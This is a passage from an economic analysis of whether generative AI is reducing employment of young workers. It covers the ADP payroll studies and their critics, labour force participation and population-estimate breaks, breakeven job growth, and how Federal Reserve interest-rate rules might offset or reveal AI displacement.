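The three Stanford economists used only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 (a balanced panel), so that headcount couldn't change just because ADP won or lost a client. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou's exposure ratings, then tracked headcount in each group by age.

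From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs that young workers held at the start, there would have been 110 if growth had been equal, but there were only 89:

(110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19 percent

About half of the gap is therefore growth that didn't happen. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent.)

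Older workers had no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed occupation groups grew by about 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the overall total. Total employment in this younger group fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones.

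The size of the decline depends somewhat on how the economists handled missing job titles, which affect about 30 percent of the sample. Where possible, they filled in a worker's occupation from the same person's earlier or later records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent with this method and by 8 percent without it.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

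Suppose a firm has 100 analysts under 26, and 40 of them leave or turn 26 each year. If it hires 40 replacements under 26, the number stays at 100. If it hires only 30, it has 90 after a year, although it hasn't dismissed anyone.

In ADP payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so firms don't seem to have been pushing out their young staff. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind because hiring slowed more there.

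The household survey shows a similar pattern. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis, Atkinson and Yamco looked at people aged 20 to 24 who had just entered the labour force. The share who found work in a highly exposed occupation within their first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. The number of young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment had not risen. A hiring slowdown like this produces no layoffs, and people who have never worked generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so the low layoff and claims figures reveal little about whether it is happening.

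Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may affect beginners most because it replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A chatbot can supply the tax rules that a new accountant has learned. An accountant with 20 years' experience also knows which of a client's explanations to doubt, and can use the chatbot to do routine work faster.

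Data on how people use Claude give this idea some support. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's AI use leaned towards automation. This effect shrank steadily with age. Using AI to assist people had no clear effect on young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. The economists also scored occupations directly on how much codified knowledge they require. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high scores, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after the economists accounted for education.

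Pay data give the theory less support. If employers wanted fewer beginners, starting pay might fall, but base pay has changed little across age groups or levels of AI exposure. Pay may be slow to adjust, however, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs exposed to AI.

### Could something else explain the gap?

The main criticism concerns timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. By June 2023, almost half of the employment decline in the study's two showcase occupations, software engineering and customer service, had already happened. Few firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot that quickly, and OpenAI didn't release a business version with data protection until August 2023.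 (Both critics are economists at Google, which sells AI, but the advertisement data do show an early decline.)

They also argue that any hiring slowdown will appear to hit young workers hardest. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves before retirement, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups keep their size, because each gains as many people from the group below as it loses to the one above. Advertisements for junior and senior positions in occupations exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel, which suggests that employers weren't singling out beginners.

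This can explain why a slowdown affects the young most, but not why it was worse in exposed occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where this later start matters less.

The Stanford economists have conceded part of the point about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that when they control for changes in each firm's total employment, the relative decline becomes significant only in 2024. They conclude that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. A 2024 start is more plausible because firms had had more time to adopt AI by then.

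**Trends before ChatGPT.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, so some of the later decline could be a return to normal. The Stanford economists checked this using firms with records going back to 2018. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The earlier gain was gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and relative employment is now about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal should have stopped at that level. AI could explain the further drop, but so could any other lasting change that began around 2022.

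**Education** is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI from 18 percentage points to 9, and the remaining gap is only weakly significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

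It isn't clear which estimate is more accurate. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate would be more accurate. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes some of AI's real effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Some evidence suggests that education isn't the whole explanation, since in occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell where exposure was high and grew where it was low.

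Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started to fall just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. The Stanford economists responded by measuring how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap almost unchanged.

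That measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. The more persuasive reply is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

The technology industry's cutbacks after the pandemic don't explain the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

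Remote work may make managers reluctant to hire beginners, whom they would have to train over video calls. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work only reduces the gap from 18 to 15 points. Both findings can be right, since the first concerns unemployment among all young graduates and the second concerns employment in particular occupations. But Lambert and Schindler, using online résumés and job advertisements, found that remote work also accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The Stanford economists couldn't reproduce that result in their own data.

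The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in the survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations.

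In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may explain some of the difference. The difference may also reflect young people moving to employers outside the ADP panel. The panel has few small firms and no new ones, and its total employment grew about twice as fast as national employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of the gap they found to the whole economy. They also say their findings are descriptive, not an estimate of what AI caused.

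### Firms that adopted AI, and government records

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared American firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, using LinkedIn résumés covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 percent of the firms and about 16 percent of the employment.

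Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters relative to the others, and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar change. The gap was still about 9 percent when the researchers compared junior with senior staff within each firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs. As in the ADP data, the decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. Departures also fell, but by less.

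This decline also began in early 2023, when AI was unreliable and few firms had built it into their work, as Iscenko and Curto Millet point out. Hosseini and Lichtinger couldn't test the reason directly, but they suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. That would make sense for a firm that doesn't want to train people for jobs it plans to eliminate. If employers were too optimistic about AI, some of those junior jobs could come back.

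Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior jobs at adopting firms were more sensitive to interest rates, but the firms could differ in other ways. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark but concluded that AI adoption had not caused it.

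A 9 percent decline in junior jobs at firms that adopt AI means a smaller decline across all firms. If adopters employ 16 percent of junior workers, the overall decline is about 1.4 percent, and other firms could be hiring some of the people that adopters no longer want.

Government records help with the concern that ADP's clients are unrepresentative. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that link workers to their employers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared more and less exposed industries within each state. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Lower hiring was again the main cause.

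By early 2025 the hiring *rate* had largely recovered, but this was because the young workforce had shrunk. A firm that hires 40 people a year into a young workforce of 100 has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If that workforce shrinks to 88 and the firm hires 35, the rate is still about 40 percent, although five fewer people get jobs.

Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025, but found no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring. Some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, so Tucker's study, like the ADP one, has difficulty separating the effects of AI from those of remote work and education. Because each industry contains many occupations, the study also can't show whether the fall in hiring was in the jobs that AI can do.

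### Why hasn't graduate unemployment jumped?

The New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026. It then fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest level in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The ADP gap, however, was still widening in mid-2026.

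One explanation is that graduates are taking other jobs. In the third quarter, 42.5 percent of employed recent graduates were in occupations that don't usually require a degree, slightly more than in the previous quarter. Some graduates could also have stopped looking for work. But Fairlie and Wu still found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment rate in summer 2026 when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching. Including those people added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

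The unemployment rate for all 20- to 24-year-olds was 8 percent in September 2026, nearly a percentage point higher than a year before, according to Marketplace's *What the low-hire, low-fire economy looks like for a new grad* (2026). Many people this age have no degree and are less likely to do the office work that AI can help with. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the think tank the Economic Policy Institute, argues that employers in all kinds of industries are hiring less, which fits their trouble finding work. But AI could still be contributing indirectly, if graduates who can't get office jobs take work that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

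### What could the gap add to the national rate?

Atkinson and Yamco found in the household survey that people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labour force, which is 15.3 million people in November 2026. By September 2025, about 15.5 percent of this age group, or 2.37 million people, worked in the most exposed third of occupations. If that number is 19 percent below what it should be, it should be 2.37 ÷ 0.81, or about 2.93 million. By this rough calculation, about 560,000 young workers are missing from these jobs.

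The number of missing workers depends heavily on which occupations are included. In the ADP sample, the two most exposed groups contained 57 percent of young workers' jobs in November 2022 and about 52 percent in June 2026. Applying the 52 percent share to the roughly 14 million employed people aged 20 to 24 gives 7.3 million exposed workers and 1.7 million missing ones. These estimates are probably too high, because exposed occupations make up an unusually large share of jobs at ADP's clients.

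The table shows how much each estimate would add to the national unemployment rate, in percentage points, depending on how many of the missing workers are unemployed:

| | Missing workers | All unemployed | A fifth unemployed | None unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey count | 560,000 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| ADP mix of occupations | 1.7 million | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that those who aren't unemployed have other jobs. If they are all studying or not looking for work instead, the labour force is smaller, which raises the unemployment rate by at most 0.04 percentage points.

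The "all unemployed" column can't be right for the larger estimate of 1.7 million missing workers, because at an unemployment rate of 8 percent, only about 1.2 million people aged 20 to 24 are unemployed for any reason. Even the smaller estimate of 560,000 would account for almost half of them. Without those 560,000, the unemployment rate for this age group would be about 4.4 percent, close to the rate for the whole population, but young people's unemployment is normally much higher.

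The 19 percent gap also overstates the number of missing jobs if young people have moved from exposed occupations to less exposed ones. When a would-be programmer takes a warehouse job instead, exposed occupations have one fewer worker and less exposed occupations have one more, so one person widens the gap twice. If young workers' employment without AI would have fallen by 2 percent in both kinds of occupation, as it did overall, exposed employment would be only about 9 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

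This evidence therefore supports an effect of at most about 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the effect could be close to zero. Atkinson and Yamco put the upper limit at 0.1 points, the low end of that range, using the decline they observed in the household survey instead of the ADP gap. Even if AI had caused the entire one-point rise in unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds over the year to September, it would have raised the national rate by only 0.09 points.

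## Is a shrinking labour force holding the unemployment rate down?

AI could be eliminating jobs while the unemployment rate falls, because people who retire or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The US labour force did shrink by 1.04 million in the year to November 2026, but mostly because of new population estimates, not because of anything workers did. Over the same year, participation dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 percent, and unemployment and employment both fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, mentions the lost million and writes that November's fall in unemployment happened for "the wrong reason", because people had left the labour force.

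### The January break

The household survey covers only a sample of people, so statisticians weight the answers to match the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They adopt new estimates every January. The 2026 update used better information from the 2020 census and showed fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over than the previous estimates, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

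About 84 percent of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force, but only about 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. If statisticians move a million people from the first group to the second, the estimated labour force shrinks by about 650,000, although nobody has quit or retired.

The bureau calculated the figures for December 2025 with both the old and the new estimates, which shows the size of the break. It did not revise the official figures for 2025, so the whole correction appears as a sudden drop in January 2026. Subtracting it from the change over the year gives a very different picture:

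| | Official change, November 2025 to November 2026 | Effect of the new estimates | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian population, 16 and over | +1,166,000 | −231,000 | +1,397,000 |
| Labour force | −1,036,000 | −1,417,000 | +381,000 |
| Employed | −123,000 | −1,432,000 | +1,309,000 |
| Unemployed | −913,000 | +15,000 | −928,000 |
| Outside the labour force | +2,202,000 | +1,185,000 | +1,017,000 |

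So the labour force probably grew slightly, and employment rose. The last column is approximate, because the bureau measured the break in December, using figures that weren't seasonally adjusted. But the payroll survey, which doesn't rely on these population estimates, also shows growth, averaging 67,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before November, or about 800,000 in all.

Under the new estimates, the participation rate was about 62.0 percent in November 2025, so it has fallen by only about 0.2 points since then. The new estimates did not change the unemployment rate.

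The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* makes a similar correction for every month back to April 2020. It assumes the survey's mix of ages and sexes was wrong by the same proportion throughout. The error more likely built up over time, but this makes little difference when comparing two Novembers.

### Who left the labour force?

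Ageing alone would lower participation by about as much as the remaining 0.2 points. In the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), Alexander Bick estimates that ageing lowers participation by about a quarter of a point a year. Morgan Stanley's estimate is 0.2 points, according to Fanzeres's *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (2026).

Participation fell further in the summer, which looked alarming for a while. Of the 0.82-point drop between December 2025 and June 2026, Bick attributed 0.35 points to the January update, 0.14 to ageing and 0.33 to changes in how likely people of a given age were to work or look for work. Almost all of the change in behaviour came in June, when participation among people aged 25 to 54 fell by about 0.6 points. Outside the early pandemic, it hadn't moved that much in a month since 1968. In July the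 overall participation rate was 61.4 percent, according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026).

According to Fanzeres, Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley warned at the time that unemployment could rise if the people who left the labour force over the summer came back. By September participation had recovered to 61.8 percent, a difference of about 1.1 million people. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in July and 4.0 percent in November, so today's low rate doesn't depend on those people having left. Part of the summer drop may reflect a fault in the seasonal adjustment, since participation also dipped and rebounded in 2025.

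Some people have probably retired earlier than usual. Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* attributes 0.55 points of a 0.80-point fall between July 2025 and July 2026 to the age mix, including the January jump, and 0.11 points to lower participation among people aged 65 and over. Economists at Bank of America think that a rise of more than 35 percent in share prices over two years made retirement easier to afford. (If AI helped to push up share prices, it may have led some people to stop working by making them richer.)

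Immigration has changed the size of the labour force much more than the participation rate. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) projects that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the United States than enter it in 2026. At the midpoint, a net outflow of 615,000, the population would fall by about 115,000, mainly because of far fewer arrivals rather than deportations, according to *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026). About 66 percent of foreign-born adults are in the labour force, compared with 61 percent of US-born adults. Even if the net outflow consisted entirely of adults, it would lower the national participation rate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

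A return to education can't explain much either. Participation among 16- to 24-year-olds, who make up 14.4 percent of the adult population, fell by 0.27 points between December and June. Even if that whole decline came from young people leaving to study, it would lower the overall participation rate by only 0.04 points, or about 107,000 people.

The number of people who have given up looking for work is also small. In November there were 328,000 "discouraged workers", who want a job and have looked in the past year but have stopped because they believe there is no work for them. That was 120,000 fewer than in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and equal to 0.2 percent of the labour force. Fanzeres adds that people who say they want a job made up only a small part of the increase in the number of people outside the labour force between January and the summer.

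### Has AI pushed people out?

Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no sign that workers exposed to AI were leaving the labour force, but their data end in early 2025, before most of the progress in AI agents.

Older workers are the obvious group to watch, since they can retire instead of retraining. Business Report's *The US workforce is shrinking in plain sight*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, mentions "technological disruption" as part of the background to some of their departures. The link is plausible, but the summary does not measure it.

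In Bick's figures, participation among people aged 55 to 64 fell by 0.68 points between December and June, equivalent to about 275,000 people. If AI pushed all of them out of the labour force, and all of them would otherwise be unemployed now, their exit lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.15 points, which is a rough upper limit. But participation in this age group often moves by as much as it did between December and June, and it fell by a similar amount in early 2025.

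### What if participation hadn't fallen?

Analysts sometimes estimate hidden unemployment by holding participation constant. With the official participation rate of November 2025 and the employment of November 2026, the calculation is:

labour force = 275.80 million × 62.5% = 172.37 million

unemployed = 172.37 million − 163.64 million = 8.74 million

unemployment rate = 8.74 ÷ 172.37 = 5.1 percent

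Brusuelas did a similar exercise in 2025 in *The declining labor supply, the jobless rate and Fed policy* and got an unemployment rate of 4.85 percent instead of the actual 4.24. He concluded that lower participation was partly masking a soft labour market.

The 5.1 percent figure is far too high as an estimate of hidden job loss, because it combines a participation rate based on the old population estimates with employment based on the new ones. With a starting participation rate of 62.0 percent instead, the labour force would have about 490,000 more people and the unemployment rate would be 4.3 percent.

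The 4.3 percent figure counts all of those 490,000 people as unemployed. If they were as likely to be employed as everyone else in the labour force, the rate would still be 4.0 percent. Many of them are retired, and some left good jobs. So falling participation over the past year has kept at most about 0.3 points of unemployment, from all causes, out of the rate, unless participation would otherwise have risen. Even at 4.3 percent, the rate would have been lower than the 4.5 percent of a year earlier.

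### Breakeven job growth

Slow growth in the labour force also changes what counts as a good month for hiring. *Breakeven job growth* is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate constant. If participation is constant too, then

breakeven = monthly growth in the adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The official adult population grew by about 97,000 a month over the year:

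97,000 × 0.618 × 0.96 ≈ 58,000

That includes January's downward correction. Without it, the population grew by about 116,000 a month and breakeven is 69,000. (This counts people in work, and economists adjust it slightly to get payroll jobs.)

Ageing lowers breakeven job growth a great deal. If participation drops by a quarter of a percentage point a year, about 57,000 people leave the labour force each month, and breakeven falls from 69,000 to about 14,000. Using Morgan Stanley's figure of 0.2 points, breakeven is about 25,000. A forecaster's assumption about participation can therefore matter as much as any data on hiring. *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* (Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou) puts breakeven in late 2025 at −3,000 jobs a month with falling participation and about 30,000 with constant participation. Its main estimate peaked at about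 250,000 in 2023, when immigration was high.

Immigration is the other large unknown. In the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (March 2026), Bick's breakeven estimates range from 15,000 to 87,000 jobs a month, depending on the immigration forecast. Each additional 10,000 people leaving per month lowered his estimate by about 5,800 jobs. Applying the same relationship to the December projections from Edelberg and her colleagues gives 17,000 to 43,000 jobs a month.

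Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, collect other estimates. Together with the consensus of forecasters that Bick cites, they range widely:

| Estimate by | Breakeven, jobs a month |
|---|---|
| Dallas Fed (late 2025) | −3,000 |
| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Brookings and AEI | 20,000 |
| Bank of America | 20,000 |
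| Oxford Economics (August 2026) | 50,000 |
| Blue Chip survey of forecasters (January 2026) | 55,000 |
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |

The average payroll gain of 67,000 a month is above all of these estimates except the last. Because unemployment fell, the Kansas City figure looks too high for the past year. By most of the other estimates, hiring that would have been very weak in 2023 was more than enough to bring unemployment down.

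Slow labour force growth does not fully explain the fall in the unemployment rate to 4.0 percent. If the labour force had grown by 381,000 and employment by only the 800,000 jobs in the payroll data, the rate would have fallen to about 4.3 percent. The rest of the decline comes from the much larger employment gain in the household survey. That survey includes the self-employed, whom the payroll data exclude, but its sample is smaller, so some of the gain may be sampling error.

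Better population data could change the estimates again. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) found that using different population estimates for the 2022 to 2024 immigration surge changed breakeven by up to 66,000 jobs a month. The population figures behind the 2026 household survey are also projections, and they are probably too high if Edelberg and her colleagues are right about migration. The next update could then remove hundreds of thousands of people from the official employment count without much effect on the unemployment rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* recommends judging the labour market by rates such as unemployment and hiring, not job growth alone.

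A low breakeven means that weak job growth is poor evidence of AI displacement, but ageing could also make displacement harder to see. When a bookkeeper retires and the firm hires an unemployed person as a replacement, unemployment falls by one, whereas if the firm gives the work to AI, unemployment stays the same and nobody is laid off. Ageing shrinks the labour force by 57,000 people a month. Goldman estimated that in mid-2026 AI was eliminating 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, at most about a quarter of that number. Losses of that size could stop unemployment from falling as fast as it otherwise would, without making it rise.

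Lower immigration does less than retirement to hold the unemployment rate down. Retirees go on spending, but immigrants who leave take their spending with them, and Wolfers points out that the economy creates fewer jobs as a result. The vacancies they leave are also often in occupations that don't suit people displaced by AI. Few laid-off bookkeepers are likely to become roofers, for example. Brown reports that employers in construction and elder care already complain of staff shortages.

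## What does the Federal Reserve count as full employment, and how much slack is there?

The Federal Reserve changes interest rates to bring unemployment back towards its full-employment level, whatever the cause of the change. If AI put a million people out of work and the Fed then cut rates enough for other employers to hire a million more, the national unemployment rate would end up where it started. In 2026, however, the Fed has raised rates because inflation is well above its target.

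Congress requires the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as the highest level of employment the economy can sustain while prices stay stable. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, unanimously reaffirmed the August 2025 wording without changes in January 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals"* (2026).

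The Federal Reserve's statement on its longer-run goals sets a 2 percent inflation target but no employment target. Monetary policy largely determines inflation in the long run, but the sustainable level of employment depends mostly on other things, such as people's ages and skills, and can't be measured directly. Officials estimate it from many indicators and expect to revise their estimates. The statement also says that employment can sometimes exceed those estimates without necessarily threatening price stability, so low unemployment isn't automatically a reason to raise interest rates.

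### Why full employment isn't zero unemployment

Even in a healthy economy, some people are always between jobs because finding one takes time, the economist Fernando Martin explains in the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026). In the flow model, 1.25 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month. If 50 percent of the unemployed found work each month instead of 30 percent, the unemployment rate would still be 1.25 ÷ 51.25, or 2.4 percent.

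Inflation usually becomes a problem well before unemployment gets that low. When few people are looking for work, employers have to offer higher pay to attract them, and many pass the cost on to customers. Economists often summarise this with an equation in which *u* is the unemployment rate and *u*\* is the natural rate:

inflation = expected inflation − *a* × (*u* − *u*\*) + other shocks

The number *a* measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. When *u* equals *u*\*, the middle term is zero and the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. The last term covers things like tariffs and oil prices, so high inflation doesn't prove that unemployment is below the natural rate.

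Policymakers regularly estimate where unemployment would settle in the long run if no further shocks hit the economy and the Fed set interest rates appropriately. In June 2026 their median estimate was 4.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). Individual estimates ranged from 3.8 to 4.5 percent, and most were between 4.0 and 4.3. (The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, did not submit one.)

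November's unemployment rate of 4.0 percent is slightly below the median estimate, by the equivalent of about 340,000 people. By policymakers' lowest estimate, about 340,000 more people could work without pushing up inflation, while by their highest, unemployment is already about 850,000 people too low.

These estimates also change over time. The midpoint of the policymakers' range fell from 5.65 percent in May 2010 to 4.15 percent in June 2026, according to FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* (2026). An unemployment rate of 5 percent would have been below the estimated full-employment rate in 2010, but today it would look like clear evidence of slack.

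### How interest rates can hide displacement

Suppose AI lets accounting firms do the same work with fewer people. Laid-off workers spend less, and other employers can fill vacancies without raising pay as much, so inflation weakens. The Fed responds by cutting interest rates. Mortgages and business loans become cheaper, so builders and manufacturers get more orders and hire. Unemployment moves back towards the natural rate, though the new jobs may be very different from the old ones.

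The unemployment rate is like the temperature inside a house with a thermostat. You can't learn much about the weather outside from the indoor temperature, because the heating makes up the difference, but you can from the fuel bill. Interest rates are the equivalent of the fuel bill, and they should be unusually low for the state of the economy if the Fed were offsetting a large loss of jobs to AI.

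The *Monetary Policy Report* includes some simple formulas that give an idea of how large the rate cuts would have to be. Officials consult these rules but don't follow them mechanically. Two of them are:

Taylor rule: *R* = *r* + *π* + 0.5 × (*π* − 2) + (*u*\* − *u*)

balanced-approach rule: *R* = *r* + *π* + 0.5 × (*π* − 2) + 2 × (*u*\* − *u*)

*R* is the interest rate the Fed should set, *π* is inflation, and *r* is the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If AI raises unemployment by one percentage point and nothing else changes, *R* falls by one point under the Taylor rule and by two under the balanced-approach rule. If inflation also drops by half a point, *R* falls by another 0.75 points under both rules.

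This offset works only if lower rates have time to take effect. They usually take many months, often more than a year, to raise employment. In the flow model, additional job losses have two thirds of their effect on unemployment within three months. The Fed could plausibly offset the losses in Goldman's slow scenario, in which AI displaces 125,000 workers a month for ten years. If AI displaced 625,000 a month, unemployment would rise long before cheaper borrowing had created enough jobs.

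Displaced workers must also be able to do the new jobs, many of which would be in construction. The low-hire, low-fire labor market makes it harder to change occupations. If too few workers can make the switch, the natural rate of unemployment goes up, and interest rate cuts raise inflation more than employment.

The Fed has plenty of room to cut interest rates. In September 2026 it raised its target range to between 3.75 and 4 percent, so it could cut by nearly four percentage points before reaching zero. Under the balanced-approach rule, that would be enough to respond to an almost two-point rise in the unemployment rate, even if inflation didn't fall.

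Inflation is the main obstacle. Rainey puts it at 3.7 percent for roughly the year to November. Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, reports that the September rate increase was the first in three years and that officials expected no cuts through 2027. Inflation then accelerated in October, and many officials signalled support for further rate increases, possibly as early as December, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026).

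The two rules show how much this limits the Fed. They use core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was about 3.2 percent in August. Policymakers' estimates from June imply a neutral rate of 1.1 percent after inflation. With unemployment at 4.0 percent and a natural rate of 4.2 percent, the Taylor rule gives:

1.1 + 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.2 = 5.1 percent

The balanced-approach rule gives an interest rate of 5.3 percent. That rate and the Taylor rule's are both well above the September range. Unemployment would have to rise to about 5.2 percent for the Taylor rule to give a rate below the midpoint of that range, or to about 4.7 percent for the balanced-approach rule to do so. By these formulas, AI could add between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points to unemployment before the Fed had a reason to cut rates.

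But the rules treat all core inflation alike, and the Fed might decide to ignore some of it as temporary. A Dallas Fed measure of inflation that leaves out unusually large price changes in either direction was only 2.4 percent in May, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026). With that figure, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 3.9 percent, which is within the September range, and any rise in unemployment would call for a cut. Severe displacement would also reduce spending and slow pay growth, which would lower inflation and eventually give the Fed more freedom to act.

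AI is one reason inflation is high. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, staff economists attribute most of the past year's rise in inflation to tariffs, costlier energy and other inputs, and higher prices for technology products. Data-centre builders have bought so many chips and other components that consumers pay more for computers and software. AI companies are also borrowing heavily, which some market commentators cited as one reason for higher government bond yields. So the investment boom creates construction jobs but makes it harder for the Fed to help people who lose jobs elsewhere.

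This is different from what Warsh had predicted. The Associated Press reports that he used to say AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, and so allow lower interest rates. Money and Banking points out that AI has so far mainly added to demand, because firms are paying for data centres that don't produce anything yet. In November, Warsh also acknowledged that AI could cause widespread job losses.

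Rising interest rates are evidence that the Fed's policy is not currently masking a large loss of jobs to AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the Fed might have raised rates sooner or further without AI. The Fed had also cut rates by 0.75 percentage points in late 2025, when the labour market was weakening, and those cuts may still have been supporting employment in 2026.

### How much slack is there?

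Slack includes idle labour that the unemployment rate leaves out, so economists look at several other measures. These are the latest ones, mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Working part time but wanting full-time work | 4.5 million (2.6% of the labour force) |
| Wanting a job but not counted as unemployed | 5.5 million (3.2%) |
| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more | 1.9 million (1.1%) |
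| Vacancies per unemployed person, October | 1.1 |
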